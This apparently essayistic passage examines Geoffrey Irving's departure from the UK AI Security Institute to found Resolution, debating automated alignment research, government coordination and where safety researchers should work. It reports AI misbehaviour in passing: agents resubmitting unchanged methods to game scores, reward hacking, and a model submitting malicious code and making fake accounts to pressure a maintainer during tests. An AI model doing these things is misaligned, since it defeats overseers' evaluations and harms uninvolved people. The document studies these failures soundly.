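Another objection is that companies may soon do alignment research faster than any group of grant holders. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small models, such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and learning from each other's results.

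For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison was uneven, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

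This is weaker evidence of companies' advantage than it first appears. In the main experiment the agents trained five small models that anyone can download, and each training run took about half an hour on a single chip. An outside group with a modest budget could have done most of the work. Only a smaller experiment, on an early version of Opus 4.8, needed a company's access to the model.

Irving had answered this kind of result three months earlier in a paper he co-wrote at AISI, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the hard part is judging what test results imply about a more capable system. Researchers can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it behaves, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Even if every result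 is correct, a hundred studies by copies of one model may share an assumption, and people who count them as independent evidence will be too confident.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose ten faults with established tests partly because of it. The two papers are therefore compatible, but it is still an open question how much of alignment resembles those ten faults.

Irving suspects that the most important part is not. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. He fears a similar failure when models pass human ability and people can no longer judge their work. If a company's methods produce a weak model, he said, the company will notice and try again, but it may not be able to try again after a powerful model turns against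 people.

Irving says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with him about this when they worked together at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. The automated methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which somewhat supports Amodei's view, but none of those models was close to superhuman.

Irving gives little weight to success on today's models but treats their failures, such as finding ways to earn a reward without doing the task, as bad news. This is reasonable, since a method that fails on an easy case is unlikely to work on a harder one. But it also means that almost no experiment on current models could reassure him.

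His own alternative has a similar weakness, because a proof about superhuman AI holds only if its assumptions do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, and the incentives went wrong even though the rewards closely followed the theory. Irving said the companies "might be right and they might be wrong" and that the world should bet on both approaches. He doesn't claim that theory will succeed where experiments fail. His argument requires only that the companies' methods have a serious chance of failing and that too few people are working on anything else.

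## 2026: The case Irving made for government work as he left it

On 15 May 2026 Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave the institute for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. He called AISI his favourite job so far, said he would keep advising it, and invited experienced researchers to take over his job. He wrote that his reasons for joining still held: technical safety research was too slow, and too few resources went into coordination, where governments had a huge role to play.

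He had become more optimistic about government work. In 2024 he argued that people find it easier to avoid risky actions when they have plenty of safe, useful alternatives, and that AISI could create more of these. He thought the options had narrowed after that but had recently "expanded enormously". He gave few details beyond saying that public and official discussion of AI was shifting.

### Resolution

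The nonprofit had launched as Sequent by mid-June. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it became Resolution about two weeks later because a friend had just named a startup Sequent. His co-founders included Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to lead research at Timaeus, a small organisation that studies how neural networks learn. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI's alignment team, and more of its researchers joined them. Resolution hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

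Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want good reasons to believe it will behave well, though they don't expect a complete proof. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, any of which could fail, and to speed them up with AI. Clark (2026) described these in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, as "under-resourced research bets". Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

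According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on the organisation's hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder so far. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a total budget of £66 million a year, according to its website.

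### Who was left at AISI

AISI kept working on alignment. In October its vacancy list still included an alignment group and an alignment red team, and it was recruiting a Research Director. It appears not to have named a new Chief Scientist. In an advertisement titled *Chief Research Officer*, the AI Security Institute sought someone to lead it jointly with its director.

Irving was one of several senior people to leave AISI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office. Irving had told 80,000 Hours that AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. He was urging researchers to join AISI while his own organisation, Resolution, was hiring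 from its alignment team. Resolution's founders admitted that recruiting the same people might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published by AISI, says this did no real-world harm and examines why the model went beyond what the testers had allowed. So a government team was doing alignment research on a frontier model after Irving left, but its own testing had caused the incident, and being a public body had not made it more careful than the companies.

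### What government gave him that companies had not

Reed asked Irving what he could do at AISI that he couldn't do at OpenAI or DeepMind. Irving said that AISI is close to national security and policy, and that other governments listen to it.

He said that researchers have to work with the national security world to judge AI risks well, because some of the knowledge they need comes from there. AISI makes the same case in an advertisement for a new team, which is meant to use expertise found only in government to build better models of the risks from AI agents than universities or companies have. It is too early to know whether the models will be better.

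AISI's published tests of Claude Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, offer some evidence about this. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network, according to its December post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Irving wrote that the Mythos results spread widely through the British government, other governments and the outside community. The results are public, but his account is the only source for how much officials used them. The results also don't show how much AISI gained from its ties to intelligence agencies, since a well-funded private group could also build a simulated network and test whether a model can break into it.

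As an example of closeness to policy, Irving says he was asked to check the wording of the Seoul Commitments. His account is again the only evidence, and he doesn't say what he changed. He had been at AISI for only a few days, so his technical knowledge must have come from his earlier jobs. Being in government let him use it while officials were still drafting.

The careers of his colleagues are better documented. Transformer reported that Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, became interim director general for AI in its parent department. In August 2026 he took charge of the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer. People from AISI could clearly reach decision-makers, but that didn't guarantee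 quick action. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung said she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moved compared with governments.

Irving also said that "sometimes governments only listen to governments". AISI would present its own research to another government alongside work from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. He believed officials paid much more attention to the combined research than they would have if METR and Apollo had gone to them directly. He named no country and no decision that changed as a result, so outsiders can't check his claim.

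There is public evidence that other governments value AISI's work. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several use Inspect, AISI's testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI also announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. But these governments were already interested in AI safety, so their cooperation is weak evidence that AISI could persuade a sceptical one. Irving advised newer institutes to do enough research to build their own skills, but not to test for every risk. They could then pool their evidence with that of AISI and nonprofits.

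Being part of a government can also make it harder for AISI to get access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take such access for granted. The White House would probably not have made that request about an American nonprofit. It did so with AISI because AISI belongs to a foreign government, which is also why, according to Irving, other governments listen to it.

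### Safer methods may be slower

In 2024 Irving had argued that competition pushes companies to move fast even when they would prefer to be careful. In 2026 he added a technical reason for governments to get involved. The alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and a company in an all-out race can't easily switch to them. He thought "even a little bit of government coordination pressure" could be enough to change that.

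He gave the example of a method that is two to ten times slower. If a training run normally takes three months, to use a made-up figure, a method twice as slow adds three months, which a short pause could cover. A method ten times as slow adds 27 months, and no company could accept that delay while its rivals kept going. More chips might shorten the wait, but the company would have to take them from other work. If the method is ten times slower, a little pressure won't be enough.

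Irving described three levels of government action. At the first, any government can act alone by building defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and perhaps AI persuasion. These defences are useful but don't change how companies train their models. At the second, governments would arrange a pause of at least a few months just before a company trains a very dangerous model, so that staff and computing power could move to safety work. At the third, several countries would sign a treaty for a longer slowdown or pause. He thought governments should attempt all three and see how far they got.

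He believed the slowdown should already have begun, and that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. They would include the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. A group that small would be easier to bring together than a large one, but each member would still have the incentive to keep going that Irving had described two years earlier. He thought one company would find it hard to slow down alone, although doing so might bring an agreement closer. He said company heads wanted to act only together, and called their reasoning "very convenient". In September, Amodei publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier".

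A treaty would need technical monitoring and human inspectors, and Irving accepted that it wouldn't affect every company equally. He expected progress to slow rather than stop. He thought the economy could keep growing for years on today's models because people had barely learned how to use them, though he conceded that stronger models would bring further benefits. He had no settled view on whether to restrict chips, research or the release of models. Officials would have to decide that before drafting anything, so the third level is still closer to an aim than a policy.

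### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Reed asked whether worried researchers who stay at AI companies are making a mistake. Irving answered that "on the margin they are in fact wrong", and that many should join governments. His main reason was that companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government or a nonprofit. But he thought it would probably be bad if they all left the companies at once.

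Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies employ 400 safety researchers and governments employ 100. Suppose the two groups' work matters equally, and the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the group. An extra researcher then adds 1/400 of a unit of value at a company and 1/100 in government, so the first to move from a company to government does four times as much good as before. The benefit of moving shrinks with each move and disappears after 150 moves, when each side has 250 researchers.

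This assumes that people are just as productive after they move. The table drops that assumption and keeps the other made-up numbers.

| Productivity in government compared with a company | Value of the first move compared with staying | Moves until the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 times as much | 150 |
| Half | Twice as much | About 67 |
| A quarter | The same | 0 |
| A tenth | 0.4 times as much | 0 |

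On these numbers, a researcher could lose half their productivity and still do more good in government. But the result also depends on assuming that both groups' work matters equally. If safety work at companies mattered four times as much, because companies decide how to train the models, nobody would have a reason to move. A researcher who could persuade a company to delay a dangerous release might be worth five ordinary colleagues, and in this example should stay.

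Irving's plans for Resolution complicate the argument. Resolution's founders want a large organisation because they expect researchers to achieve more when many work closely together, whereas the argument assumes diminishing returns. Both claims can be true if a group needs a minimum number of people to work well and companies passed that number long ago. In that case, a single researcher who joins a very small government team may add less than the example suggests.

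Many researchers have specialised skills that they could use best at a company. Irving replied to this objection that people tend to see themselves as a "special snowflake" whose project nobody else would continue. He asked them to think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, who could advise a government on many subjects while the company partly filled the gap they left. His argument is convincing for people who would move into advising, but less so for someone whose expertise is in full-scale training runs, which Irving himself considers easier to study inside a company.

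The replacement a company hires may also be less worried about safety. Irving described a possible "evaporative cooling effect" at AI companies. If the people who doubt that good behaviour will carry over to stronger models leave, those who remain will be more confident on average that it will, and they will make the decisions. On influence, he replies that AISI has already strengthened companies' safeguards from outside, and that a researcher who joins a company to try something different may get drawn into urgent work on current models.

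The case for working inside a company is clearest in the post that launched Resolution. Irving, Murfet and their co-founders acknowledged that joining one would have given them access to models, good security and a view of how training was going, and that people inside companies are best placed to tackle some problems. They still wanted frontier models to automate their research, and thought companies might not share these unless Resolution invested heavily in security. They also warned that a company might be unable to share a model if others had a say in who got access. The White House request to withhold models from AISI came about three months later.

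Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar appeal on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He isn't an entirely independent voice. The AI Security Institute, Irving's former employer, has listed Bengio as a member of its advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, has a biography of Irving on its website. The title of Bengio's post makes no exception for people who are unusually useful where they are, whereas Irving's argument allows some to stay.

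### Does it have to be a government?

Irving's argument about diminishing returns also applies to nonprofits, and he chose to work at one. Companies do let nonprofits see some of their internal workings. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

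On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Irving's work on safety cases was meant to replace this inability argument before it stopped being true. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

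METR examined Anthropic's evidence and publicly called it inadequate without being part of a government. It couldn't force Anthropic to show it anything, but neither can AISI. In some ways a nonprofit is freer, because its staff don't have to speak as civil servants. Resolution's founders gave this as a reason to stay independent, writing "We might need to yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that they should publish such obstacles as they found them instead of saving them for one big warning.

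Nonprofits, however, have to worry about their donors. Resolution depends on a single funder for now and hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich from Anthropic's stock market listing will greatly increase the money available for safety. Some of that wealth would lose value if governments slowed AI down, and Resolution's research might recommend that they do so.

The advantages Irving attributed to government mostly help with assessing threats and getting countries to act together. They matter much less for proving theorems about debate, and he took that work to a nonprofit, along with some of the people who did it at AISI. If Resolution finds an obstacle serious enough to justify a pause, it can publish the proof, but only governments could make every company stop. Governments would need their own staff who could tell whether the proof was right.
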